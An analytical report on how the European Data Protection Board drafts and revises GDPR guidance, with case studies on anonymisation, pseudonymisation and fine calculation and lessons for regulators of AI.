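# Regulating fast-changing technology through repeated guidance: the European Data Protection Board's record and its lessons for AI regulators

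## Why regulators use guidance, and what the European Data Protection Board can do

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal information, has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers almost every organisation that handles data about people in the EU, from village dentists to Google. National regulators enforce it, and their heads sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works out how they should all interpret it. The Board does much of this through guidance, which is published text explaining what a regulator takes a law to mean. A regulator can rewrite its guidance without going back to a parliament. The EU's 2024 AI Act relies on similar instruments for a technology that changes even faster.

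### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can write a precise rule, which fixes the answer in advance, or a general standard, which sets a test for someone to apply later. Article 8 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (EUR-Lex consolidated text, 2016) contains both. Children aged 16 or over can consent on their own to an online service's use of their data, while younger children need a parent's agreement, though countries may set the age as low as 13. A company can apply this rule without a lawyer. The service must also make "reasonable efforts" to check that the parent agreed, "taking into consideration available technology". This standard can still apply as age-checking software changes, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to build the sign-up page this month.

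In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) compares rules and standards by who bears their costs and when. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to find the right answer before anyone has acted. Standards shift the cost to the people who must guess what the words require, and then to the judge or official who applies them after the fact. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what a law requires, so a standard that acquires its content only after they have acted guides them less well. On this reasoning the GDPR looks like a poor candidate for standards, because organisations all over Europe face the same few questions, such as whether they may keep personal data or share it with a supplier, and each pays separately to guess the answer.

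But any precise rule covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct, and the mismatch grows as the technology it regulates changes.

### Steering a technology before anyone understands it

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the timing problem, still called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and Collingridge wrote that control "has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells the example of the motor car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the trouble with air pollution and leaded petrol. Collingridge recommended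 favouring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo.

Croy doubts that this helps much. The ability to change course costs money, and early on nobody can say how bad the mistakes will be, so it is unclear how much of that ability is worth buying. Croy suggests a milder approach of pursuing several options, making sure that some can be corrected, and using whatever predictions exist, since ignorance is rarely total.

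Regulators have also done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and examines where regulators managed with one of them weak. They did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with exhaust fumes. They also did well in civil aviation, where a modest number of competent organisations could build caution into equipment and training. They struggled where harm depends on how people use a technology, as with smartphones, one of Parson's examples, and where a technology is so loosely defined that legal boundaries around it fall in the wrong place. Parson includes artificial intelligence among the loosely defined technologies.

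Data protection seems to be at the difficult end of this range. The same location record can help plan a bus timetable or help a stalker find someone, and a legislature cannot list the bad uses in advance. So the GDPR relies heavily on standards, and regulators have the job of specifying what those standards require before firms act.

### Guidance, and revising it on purpose

Guidance is a middle course between Kaplow's two options. The law stays general, but the regulator publishes an interpretation that firms can consult before they act, much as they would consult a rule. If the interpretation turns out badly or the technology changes, the regulator can replace it. Passing new legislation is slower. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and the EU adopted it in April 2016.

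Guidance is not law, so a court may disagree with it even when a firm has followed it. Critics also object that officials are writing something close to law without a legislature's vote. That objection gets stronger as firms follow guidance more closely.

Planned adaptive regulation is the theory of revising policy deliberately rather than haphazardly. *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015), a briefing from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), limits the term to policies that include, from the outset, a commitment to periodic re-evaluation and a working arrangement for collecting new information to use in it.

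That definition closely follows *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), which found only five examples of the practice among 32 American government initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety. McCray, Oye and Petersen discarded more than half of the 32 because they could not confirm that the agency had carried the initiative out, or because it did not affect the substance of a rule. Six of the discarded cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other initiatives failed to qualify because the agency had either changed rules without studying them or studied them without making changes. The highway safety regulator, for instance, produced a series of reports on the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

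The most developed of the five was the Environmental Protection Agency's system of air quality standards. Congress required a scientific review of each standard every five years, and the reviews led to changes. The standard for airborne particles at first covered all suspended matter, but it came to focus on particles under 10 micrometres and then on those under 2.5, as evidence accumulated that small particles do the most damage. Even so, the agency fell behind schedule and began several reviews only after opponents had sued and won court orders, which suggests that a promise of review needs someone who can enforce it.

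The GDPR's requirements for the Board are looser than that. Under Article 70, it must review how its guidelines work in practice, but at no set interval, whereas the Commission must report on the GDPR as a whole every four years. By the IRGC's test, the Board is free to adapt but doesn't have much of a plan for doing so.

This bears on the main objection to revisable rules, which the IRGC raises, that firms invest less when the rules may change under them. The IRGC replies that change is coming anyway, and that scheduled revision is easier for firms to handle than a rigid rule that grows outdated until a crisis forces an overhaul. That is a good reply for revisions firms can anticipate, but it does less for a firm that learns of a new interpretation on the day of publication. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, takes scheduled revision furthest,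 proposing that public bodies using advanced AI review their controls every quarter or half-year and agree in advance which events will trigger stricter ones. Nobody has yet tested that framework.

### The GDPR in brief

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including names, location data and the online identifiers that advertisers attach to browsers. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It may use the data only if it has one of the six legal bases in Article 6: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party. The last is a pure standard, because someone has to judge whether the person's own interests and rights outweigh those legitimate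 interests. A firm that misjudges this can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent public body such as the French CNIL or the Irish Data Protection Commission. When a firm operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority. The main establishment is normally the firm's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about data and can have them carried out. Meta, Google and TikTok all run their European business from Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on all three.

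Other authorities also have a say if they are "concerned", meaning that the firm has an establishment in their country, the processing substantially affects people there, or someone has complained to them. The meaning of "substantially affects" is unclear, and the legislators expected guidance to settle it. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, a law firm's online edition of the GDPR's rules on cooperation, provides for Board guidelines on this point.

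In a cross-border case, the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection must clearly show the significance of the risks the draft poses to people's rights. The lead authority then either accepts the objection and circulates a revised draft, or rejects it and refers the case to the Board.

### The Board and its instruments

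Before 2018 the national authorities met in the Article 29 Working Party, named after an article of the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Many lawyers treated its opinions as the best available reading of the law, but its role was advisory and it had no way to settle disputes between its members. The Board replaced it on the day the GDPR began to apply, and at its first meeting the Board endorsed sixteen of the Working Party's guidelines on the new law.

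The Board consists of the head of one data protection authority from each member state and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The Commission and the authorities of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend without a vote. Article 69 forbids the Board to take instructions from anyone. According to the EDPB's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, it had a budget of only €8.8 million and 47 staff, and the head of its secretariat said that staffing no longer matched the workload.

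The GDPR gives the Board four sets of powers, and they differ a good deal in force.

| Instrument | GDPR article | Who sets it going | Whom it binds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 70 | The Board, or the Commission by request | Nobody, formally | None |
| Consistency opinion on a draft measure | 64(1) | A national authority, which must ask before it adopts certain measures | Nobody directly, but the authority must take "utmost account" of it | 8 weeks, plus 6 for complex matters |
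| Consistency opinion on a general question | 64(2) | Any national authority, the Board's chair or the Commission | Nobody directly | 8 weeks, plus 6 for complex matters |
| Binding decision | 65 | Usually a lead authority that rejects an objection | The lead authority and the other authorities concerned | 1 month, plus 1 for complex matters |
| Urgent opinion or urgent binding decision | 66 | A national authority that sees an urgent need to act | As for the ordinary opinion or decision | 2 weeks |

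Guidelines are the broadest of these. Under Article 70, *Tasks of the Board (2016)*, the Board can issue them on almost any topic within the GDPR, on its own initiative or, where relevant, at the Commission's request. In 2025 it adopted three new guidelines, finalised another after public consultation, and endorsed a set written jointly with the Commission. A national authority can depart from a guideline without breaking any rule, and a court can disregard it. In practice guidelines carry weight because the authorities that enforce the law write them together, so a firm can tell from them roughly how its regulator thinks. The Board has no deadline for drafting them.

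Opinions under Article 64(1) are a form of quality control. An authority must ask for one before it approves, for example, a multinational's internal rules for sending data abroad. Opinions under Article 64(2) are optional and let the Board answer a new legal question within weeks. Under the EDPB's (2025) internal guidance on the procedure, the question must be of general application or have actual effects in at least two member states, and the Board will rule only on the legal issue, not on an individual case. If a lead authority and two other authorities run into an unsettled point about reusing data for a new purpose, for example, they can put it to the Board, wait for the answer, and then finish the case themselves.

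Much of the EDPB's guidance on the procedure deals with authorities' attempts to use it against one another. An authority that disagrees with the direction of another authority's case cannot request an opinion to settle the disagreement early; it has to wait for the draft decision and object. It also cannot use an opinion to speed up an investigation, make another authority prioritise a case, or demand a particular sanction. It can request one if a lead authority refuses to answer requests for help. Companies, campaign groups and individuals cannot request opinions, so a firm with a novel product must persuade a national authority, the Board's chair or the Commission to put its question to the Board, the only body that could give it an answer for the whole EU.

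An opinion has more force than the table shows. If an authority does not follow one, any other authority concerned, or the Commission, can refer the matter back to the Board under Article 65, and the Board's decision is then binding.

Article 65 mainly covers the deadlock described earlier, in which the lead authority rejects an objection, but it also covers disputes over which authority should lead. The Board needs a two-thirds majority. If it cannot reach one within the time limit, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie. The ruling is addressed to the authorities, not the company, which is affected when the lead authority issues its final decision, at most a month later. Companies and authorities sometimes challenge these rulings. The cases pending against the Board in the EU courts in 2025 included actions by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok, and the Irish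 authority had also brought one.

In an emergency, Article 66 allows an authority that cannot wait for the lead authority to impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the Board for an opinion or a binding decision, which the Board adopts by simple majority.

The authorities also run a coordinated enforcement action each year. The Board picks a topic (the right of access in 2024, the right to erasure in 2025), and authorities that choose to join examine how organisations in their own countries comply with the rules on it. Each authority uses its existing powers, and the Board publishes the pooled results.

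### Clarity, speed and consistency

Guidance is clear to a firm when the firm can use it to predict how an authority will judge its conduct. Length is a poor measure of clarity. A sixty-page guideline that lists a dozen factors without indicating how much each one matters may add little to Article 6 of the GDPR, whereas a single worked example close to the firm's own business can be enough for it to make that prediction.

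Speed is the time from a question arising to a usable answer. The question arises when firms begin the new practice, which may be years before the Board puts it on an agenda. The end point is less clear, because the Board usually publishes a guideline as a draft for consultation and finalises it later, and a cautious firm may not want to rebuild a system around a draft.

Consistency means that similar cases get similar answers, across countries and over time. Differences between countries are easier to spot, and the Board planned a web form for 2026 where anyone could report conflicts between national guidance and its own. Consistency over time is harder to judge because guidance is meant to be changeable. Giving a new answer to an old question is reasonable if the technology or case law has changed, but not if only a committee's membership has.

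Clarity, consistency and speed conflict. Consultation makes a text clearer but delays it, and the objection procedure brings national authorities into line but takes months. Legislators have begun to address the delay, but only in enforcement. Regulation 2025/2518, which applies from 2 April 2027, introduces new steps and deadlines for cross-border investigations, while guidelines still have no deadline.

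## How a guideline is written, and how long it takes

Under Article 70 of the GDPR, the Board must consult interested parties on its guidance "where appropriate" and give them a reasonable period to comment. The law leaves the rest of the procedure to the Board, whose routine starts with a two-year work programme and ends with translation. Several of the steps take only weeks, but the whole process can take years. A company already storing customer records on a blockchain when the GDPR took effect in May 2018 waited almost seven years for the Board's draft guidelines on blockchain, and another fifteen months for the final version.

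### From work programme to first draft

A guideline usually starts as an entry in the Board's work programme. The members approve the programme at a plenary, the meeting of all the heads of authorities. They voted unanimously for the 2026–2027 programme at the April plenary (EDPB, 2026).

Work on a guideline in the programme begins only when one of the Board's expert subgroups receives a mandate, which sets the scope of the text. The subgroups consist of specialists from the national authorities, and each has its own field. For example, the technology subgroup works on anonymisation, and the compliance, e-government and health subgroup produced the guidelines on scientific research.

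Within the subgroup, one or more rapporteurs write the draft and present it to their colleagues. Most rapporteurs come from national authorities. Berlin's data protection authority, for example, says in a press release that it took a leading part in writing the anonymisation guidelines (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026). The Board's secretariat in Brussels also writes drafts and sometimes acts as lead rapporteur.

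When a subgroup needs a decision on a point of principle, it asks the plenary. In April 2026 the heads of authorities spent part of their meeting giving the technology subgroup "orientations" on anonymisation. The Board blacked out the points in the published minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether the authorities disagreed, or about what.

The staff needed for this stage also have other work with deadlines. The 47 staff in 2025 included people at the European Data Protection Supervisor who handle the secretariat's administration, so fewer than 47 were available to work on texts. That year the secretariat organised more than 500 meetings, about two for every working day. The EDPB reports that the secretariat also led the drafting of 21 opinions and contributed to eight more. The Board was a party to 15 cases in the EU courts that year. The budget of €8.8 million has to cover salaries, computer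 systems, interpreters and translators.

An Article 64 opinion is due within eight weeks and a court sets its own timetable, but a guideline can always be postponed, so work on guidelines probably suffers. Isabelle Vereecken, who runs the secretariat, now thinks the secretariat should have asked for more staff from the beginning. It secured an increase for 2026.

The national authorities also seem stretched. At the April 2026 plenary, the chair, Anu Talus, made a last call for a new coordinator of the subgroup on cooperation, as the previous coordinator's term had ended. If nobody volunteered, Talus planned to appoint two people from the secretariat temporarily.

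The plenary schedule is a smaller obstacle. The Board held its 118th plenary in mid-April 2026 and its 122nd in early July, or about one every three weeks, so a finished text does not have to wait long for a vote.

The guidelines on scientific research show how long the drafting stage can last. The Board held an event for researchers and other interested parties in April 2021 and adopted its first draft in April 2026. In the meantime, the Board and the Supervisor issued joint opinions on several legislative proposals that affected research, including the European Health Data Space, a scheme for sharing medical records across borders. That work probably helped with the guidelines, but it probably also took up some of the same people's time. A university that wanted to know in 2021 how broadly it could word a patient's consent to future studies had to wait five years for the Board's view.

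### Two votes and a consultation

The plenary votes on a guideline twice, once on the draft and once on the final version. The GDPR requires only a simple majority, but the EDPB's *Rules of Procedure* (2022) commit members to work by consensus where possible. Members sometimes disagree, as in April 2026, when they approved a letter to the Commission about registration rules for international non-governmental organisations by 23 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. At the same meeting they adopted the research guidelines unanimously.

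The first vote produces "version 1.0", which the Board publishes for comment. Consultations vary in length. The Board planned six weeks for the pseudonymisation guidelines in early 2025 and ten weeks for the guidelines on scientific research. It gave people until 30 October 2026, about sixteen weeks, to comment on the anonymisation guidelines. Anyone can respond, and the Board publishes the responses.

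Then the drafters revise the text. Comments on the draft guideline on Article 48, which deals with demands for personal data from courts and authorities outside Europe, led the Board to cover two situations that it had not addressed properly. In one, the foreign authority sends its demand to a processor, a firm that handles data on another organisation's behalf. In the other, a parent company outside Europe, for example in the United States, receives the demand and asks its European subsidiary for the data. Both are common enough that a guideline without them would have left many firms unsure what to do.

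Readers used to have to compare the draft and final versions of a guideline to see what the comments had changed. At a meeting in Helsinki in July 2025, the Board promised to report publicly on the outcome of consultations. It published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) with a tracked-changes copy and a report on the consultation.

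Joint guidelines also need the other institution's agreement. For example, the Board and the Commission jointly wrote the guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, and both have to adopt the final text.

The Board drafts in English, although the EU has 24 official languages, and translation comes last. On the German pages of its website, the blockchain guidelines of July 2026 have an English title, while a guideline from October 2024 has a German one. A small firm in Bavaria may therefore have to wait longer for a final text in German.

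### How long it takes

For each of seven recent guidelines, the table shows the time from when the question arose to the first draft, and from the first draft to the final version. The second period is easy to date, but the first depends on what counts as the start. For most texts, the table uses the date the relevant law began to apply. The dates for drafts come mainly from the annual report, and those for final versions from the Board's announcements, including its September 2026 announcement of the final guidelines on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and their content.

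| Guideline | Question open since | First draft | Wait for a draft | Final version | Draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands from foreign authorities (Article 48) | GDPR applies, May 2018 | December 2024 | 6½ years | June 2025 | 6 months |
| Digital Services Act and GDPR | Act applies in full, February 2024 | September 2025 | 19 months | September 2026 | 12 months |
| Blockchain | GDPR applies, May 2018 | April 2025 | Almost 7 years | July 2026 | 15 months |
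| Pseudonymisation | GDPR applies, May 2018 | January 2025 | Over 6½ years | None by autumn 2026 | Over 20 months so far |
| Digital Markets Act and GDPR | Platforms' duties begin, March 2024 | October 2025 | 19 months | None by May 2026 | Over 6 months |
| Scientific research | Board's own event, April 2021 | April 2026 | 5 years | Consultation ended June 2026 | Not yet known |
| Anonymisation | Previous opinion, 2014 | July 2026 | 12 years | Consultation ended October 2026 | Not yet known |

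The three finished guidelines took six, twelve and fifteen months from draft to final version. Three are too few to establish a typical time, and counting only finished guidelines leaves out slow ones such as the pseudonymisation guideline, which is unfinished and has already taken more than fifteen months.

The longer delay comes before the first draft. The date for blockchain is the most debatable in the table, because Bitcoin, the first widely used blockchain, has run since 2009, long before the GDPR, and business interest grew gradually afterwards. Counting from 2009 would make the wait for a draft sixteen years, and counting from when many European firms had adopted blockchain would make it less than seven. On any reasonable count, the wait was several times as long as the revision.

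The Board was much quicker with questions that came from new EU laws. It produced drafts on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act 19 months after their main duties began, but took five to twelve years on the other questions. A new law has a start date and a Commission department asking for answers, which a new technology usually lacks. Generative AI falls in between. The Board published its first draft on collecting training data from the web, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

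The Board's yearly output also bears on speed. By June 2026 the EDPB listed 55 guidelines and nine recommendations, a closely related type of text, on its website:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The list contains 38 texts from the first four years and 24 from the next four. The Board appears to count new drafts and newly finalised texts together, because the seven entries for 2025 match that year's five guidelines, one of them a final version, plus two sets of recommendations. In a year with few entries, the Board may therefore have started many texts but finished few.

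Still, a fall of more than a third is hard to explain by counting alone. In the early years the topics were obvious, because every authority needed a common reading of the GDPR's basic terms. Later the Board had to settle disputes between authorities and then deal with lawsuits over the results. It was a party to 15 court cases in 2025, ten of which dated from 2023.

The Board's output rose in the summer of 2026. Between July and September it adopted drafts on anonymisation, on web scraping and on when authorities should impose fines, and final versions on blockchain and the Digital Services Act. These five texts bring the year's total to at least that of 2025.

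### Anonymisation, from 2014 to 2026

A hospital that wants to share patient records for research can protect the patients in two ways. It can replace each name with a code and keep the key separately, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. Or it can change the data until nobody could realistically trace a record back to a patient, which is anonymisation. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so the hospital's duties under it depend on whether the dataset counts as anonymous.

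For twelve years the main guidance on when data counts as anonymous was Opinion 05/2014 of the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor. The Working Party proposed three tests: whether someone could pick out an individual's record, link records about the same individual, or infer something about that individual from the data. It applied them strictly. If a controller removed the names from part of a dataset and shared that part but kept the original, the Working Party still regarded the shared part as personal data.

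The Board never formally endorsed this opinion, which dealt with the 1995 directive. Lawyers and authorities kept using it because they had nothing newer.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, meanwhile took a different approach. In the *Breyer* case of 2016, it had to decide whether a visitor's IP address was personal data for the operator of a website. The Court asked whether that operator had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the visitor, so the answer can depend on who holds the data. The Board could have revised the 2014 opinion then, or at any time after 2018, but it did not publish a replacement until 2026.

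The Board took up pseudonymisation first, and put its *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) out for consultation in January 2025. In the draft, it said that coded data remain personal as long as someone could reasonably combine them with the key, even if different parties hold the data and the key. Lexgo's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on pseudonymisation*, an article on a Belgian legal news site, soon pointed out that the Board had cited none of the Court's relevant cases, and that a judgment on almost exactly this question was pending.

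That case was *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*. The Single Resolution Board is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the agency asked former shareholders and creditors for comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with each name replaced by a code. Deloitte did not have the key linking codes to names. The Supervisor found that the agency should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The agency replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands. A lower court agreed with the agency, the Supervisor appealed, and the European Data Protection Board joined the case on the Supervisor's side.

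On 4 September 2025, the Court ruled that the agency should have told people about Deloitte, because the duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the agency knew who everyone was. But the Court rejected the idea that coded data are always personal for everybody. In practice, as Wery (2025) explained in *Pseudonymisation*, data can stop being personal for the party that receives them.

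The ruling undercut part of the January draft. Suppose the hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute that has no realistic way of identifying the patients. Under the draft, the institute would probably have been handling personal data, with the duties that brings, because the hospital still had the key. After the ruling, the answer depends on whether the institute itself can realistically identify the patients, so it may have no duties under the GDPR. The hospital's duties stay the same.

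In December 2025 the Board held an online event on what to do next, with more than a hundred participants from companies, law firms, universities and campaign groups. It divided them into four groups and asked them four questions. According to LaCasse's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop*, these included how a controller can judge a recipient's ability to identify people, and which means of identification count as "reasonably likely". Participants asked above all for practical tools. Some also wanted to know how the ruling applies when two organisations are jointly responsible for data that only one of them can see.

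On 18 February 2026, when the Board published its report on the event, the pseudonymisation guidelines were still "ongoing work", according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. At the April plenary, the members decided to prioritise the anonymisation guidelines and set up a "sprint team" to finish them, and the EDPB (2026) announced that the work would be complete by the summer. The Board adopted the draft anonymisation guidelines on 7 July, less than twelve weeks after the plenary.

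In *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB accepts that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, as with the hospital and the research institute. However, if a shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the shop's instructions, the agency has to treat the records as personal because they are personal for the shop. Otherwise firms could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. The Board has also dropped the old insistence on deleting the original records, so a controller can now keep them and still produce anonymous data from them.

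The three tests remain but are now called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. A dataset that passes all three can safely be treated as anonymous. If it fails any of them, the controller looks more closely at whether anyone could really single a person out, and the data may still be anonymous.

Controllers can run the tests in two ways. The contextual approach considers what each likely holder of the data could do with them, so it follows the Court closely but requires the controller to know a good deal about the recipients. The simplified approach ignores differences between holders. It is easier and more cautious, so a firm that uses it may treat some data as personal when the law does not require it. Offering both is a sensible answer to the requests for practical tools, because a municipal library cannot reasonably be expected to do the same analysis as a large data broker.

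In a footnote, the Board also addresses a common worry about revisable guidance, that firms will have to redo work they did in good faith. A controller that found its data anonymous under the 2014 opinion does not have to assess them again. The Board calls it good practice to reconsider the risk periodically, though it did not periodically reconsider the opinion itself.

The consultation on the draft anonymisation guidelines closed on 30 October 2026. The 2014 opinion formally remains in place until the Board adopts a final text. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that this text is meant to replace the opinion. The Board had not published final pseudonymisation guidelines by autumn 2026 either, although the lawyers Pearce and Henderson had expected them before the end of 2025 (*EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance*, 2025).

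Both texts could need rewriting again, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Board and the Supervisor urged the legislators to reject the change, arguing that it would significantly narrow the definition and did not accurately reflect the Court's case law.

### The case for taking time

The best argument for a slow procedure is that it produces agreement, and a non-binding text is of little use to a firm without it. If the Board had adopted the research guidelines by 15 votes to 13, a university running a study in ten countries would have learned that several of its regulators probably read the law differently, which it more or less knew already. The drawback of seeking consensus is that a few reluctant authorities can delay a text that most members would have approved much earlier.

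Consultation is also worth the time it takes, as the changes to the Article 48 guidelines show, but it accounts for little of the delay. The Board took fifteen months to finalise its blockchain draft. Even if that consultation had lasted sixteen weeks, as long as the one on anonymisation, more than eleven months would have remained for reading the comments, revising the text and agreeing on it. A shorter consultation would save a few weeks, but the Board would receive fewer comments.

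A slower process also lowers the risk of reversal, and the pseudonymisation guidelines are the strongest evidence for this in the Board's favour. If the Board had finalised them in July 2025, after six months, the time it took for the Article 48 guidelines, the final text would have been in conflict with the Court within two months. Firms would have rebuilt their data-sharing arrangements around it and then had to start again. Instead, the Board only had to revise a draft.

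But this is partly luck. The Board was taking part in the case and knew that the question was open, so it could have held back the affected passages or marked them as provisional and finished the rest. The 2014 opinion also shows that a regulator that is slow to revise its guidance may announce few reversals even when the guidance is wrong. After *Breyer* the opinion fitted the Court's approach poorly, and for ten years careful firms had to choose between the regulators' text and the judges'.

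The delay between draft and final version may also do less harm than it appears from the table, because people start using drafts at once. In May 2026 the Commission was working out how Alphabet, Google's parent company, should share search data with rival search engines under the Digital Markets Act without exposing the people who had typed the searches. The joint guidelines on that act by the Commission and the Board were still a draft, but Talus (2026), commenting for the Board, welcomed the Commission's efforts to put them into practice. The Commission had co-written them, though, and Alphabet has plenty of lawyers who can judge which passages are likely to survive. A hospital with one data protection officer is in a weaker position, and the wait for a final text makes that officer's job harder.

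That defence does not cover the years before a first draft, when there is no text to use. The sprint team made a difference at this stage. The Board gave a few people a clear mandate and a deadline, and could still aim for unanimity and hold a long consultation. The experiment is limited evidence, since the technology subgroup had already done much of the work by April 2026 and the final version is still to come. At the April plenary, two members discussed using sprint teams for other texts, and it was suggested that the Board first look at how this one had turned out.

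## Whether the guidelines made the law clearer

The Board has been far more precise about the fines firms risk than about whether their plans are lawful. Its guidelines on fines give percentages and euro amounts, whereas its guidelines on legitimate interests and scientific research mostly list factors for firms to weigh.

### Calculating a fine

The GDPR sets maximum fines but no minimum. For breaches of basic rules, such as using data without a legal basis, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For others, such as poor security, it is half that. Authorities had to decide for themselves how large a fine should be within these limits. The Dutch and German authorities drew up fine models in 2019, and a German court sharply criticised the German model in 2020 for its emphasis on turnover, according to a briefing by the law firm Orrick, *EDPB Releases New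 Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022).

The authorities then agreed on a common method in the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). An authority first works out what conduct it is punishing and whether several breaches count as one. It sets a starting amount, raises or lowers it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and checks that it does not exceed the legal maximum. Finally, it checks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

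Most of the numbers concern the starting amount. If the gym company sold its members' email addresses and visit records to a maker of protein powder without a legal basis, the maximum fine would be €20 million, because that is more than 4% of the company's turnover (€3.2 million). The authority grades the seriousness of the breach as low, medium or high, based on factors such as how long it lasted, how many people it affected, how sensitive the data were and whether the company acted on purpose. The starting amount is up to 10% of the maximum for a low grade, 10–20% for a medium one and 20–100% for a high one.

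The authority may then reduce that amount for a smaller firm. If turnover is between €50 million and €100 million, it can cut the amount to between 8% and 20% of the original. The Board says firms higher in a turnover band should generally get a higher percentage. The gym company's €80 million turnover is three-fifths of the way up its band, and three-fifths of the way from 8% to 20% is about 15%. The last column below uses that 15%, and the other amounts are the Board's own.

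| Seriousness | Starting amount before the cut | After a cut to 8–20% | After a cut to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €0–2 million | €0–400,000 | €0–300,000 |
| Medium | €2–4 million | €160,000–800,000 | €300,000–600,000 |
| High | €4–20 million | €320,000–4 million | €600,000–3 million |

For a breach in the middle of the medium grade, the company's lawyer would estimate a starting amount of €450,000, a little over half a percent of turnover. The estimate depends on the authority choosing a percentage near 15%, which the Board recommends only as a general rule. If the authority can choose any percentage from 8% to 20%, a starting amount of €350,000 could fit any of the three grades. Two authorities that both graded the breach medium could start at €160,000 and €800,000 respectively. An authority can also skip the cut if it thinks it unnecessary.

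The guidelines give figures for the starting amount of a fine but not for the adjustments that follow. The Board says that no table or percentage can set in advance how much an aggravating or mitigating factor should change the fine, though it does say whether most factors should raise or lower it. A clean record does not reduce the fine, because compliance is the norm, and neither does ordinary cooperation with investigators. A company that repairs the harm before it learns of the investigation is more likely to get a reduction. The final amount can still be anything up to €20 million.

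An authority also doesn't have to reveal its starting amount or how much each circumstance added, which limits what a lawyer can learn from published decisions. If the gym company is fined €700,000, it may be unable to tell whether the authority started at €450,000 and added for bad behaviour or started at €700,000 and added nothing.

In its defence, the Board says that it set out to harmonise the method and never promised equal outcomes, and that its figures are not "price tags". This is reasonable up to a point, since a company that knew the exact fine in advance could treat it as a business expense. Even a loose method is a big improvement on a range from nothing to €20 million, especially for small firms. In one of the Board's examples, a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 sells its customers' sensitive data. The breach is highly serious, so the starting amount is between €4 million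 and €20 million, but the authority cuts this to 0.25% of that amount, or €10,000 to €50,000.

The method is for setting the size of a fine once an authority has decided to impose one. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on how to decide whether to impose a fine, which replace advice inherited from the Article 29 Working Party. The authority first checks that the law allows a fine for the breach, that it can fine this particular party, and that the party acted intentionally or negligently. It then considers aggravating and mitigating factors. A minor breach will generally not lead to a fine, though the authority may issue a reprimand, which is a formal finding of fault without a payment. For other breaches, there is a strong presumption in favour of a fine. Finally, the authority considers whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and it can depart from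 the presumption if the case gives it a reason. The Board illustrates these steps with 14 examples.

The gym company can now expect a fine for selling its members' data, because that is clearly not a minor breach. However, only days before the Board's announcement, Germany's federal and state authorities issued a short guide to their powers, the DSK's *Kurzpapier Nr. 2 Aufsichtsbefugnisse/Sanktionen* (2026), in which they describe a fine as neither automatic after a breach nor reserved for exceptional cases. The two positions are compatible, since the Board allows exceptions, but a firm that read only the German paper would probably think it had a better chance of avoiding a fine.

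### Weighing factors

Suppose the gym company has a more ordinary plan to use members' visit records to predict who is about to cancel, and to email those people a discount. It would rather not ask everyone for consent, so it turns to legitimate interests, the legal basis that requires weighing its interests against its members'.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), finalised on 10 November 2026, set out three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, meaning lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. The company must need the data to pursue that interest, and the members' interests and rights must not outweigh it. The company must assess all three conditions before it starts and record the assessment.

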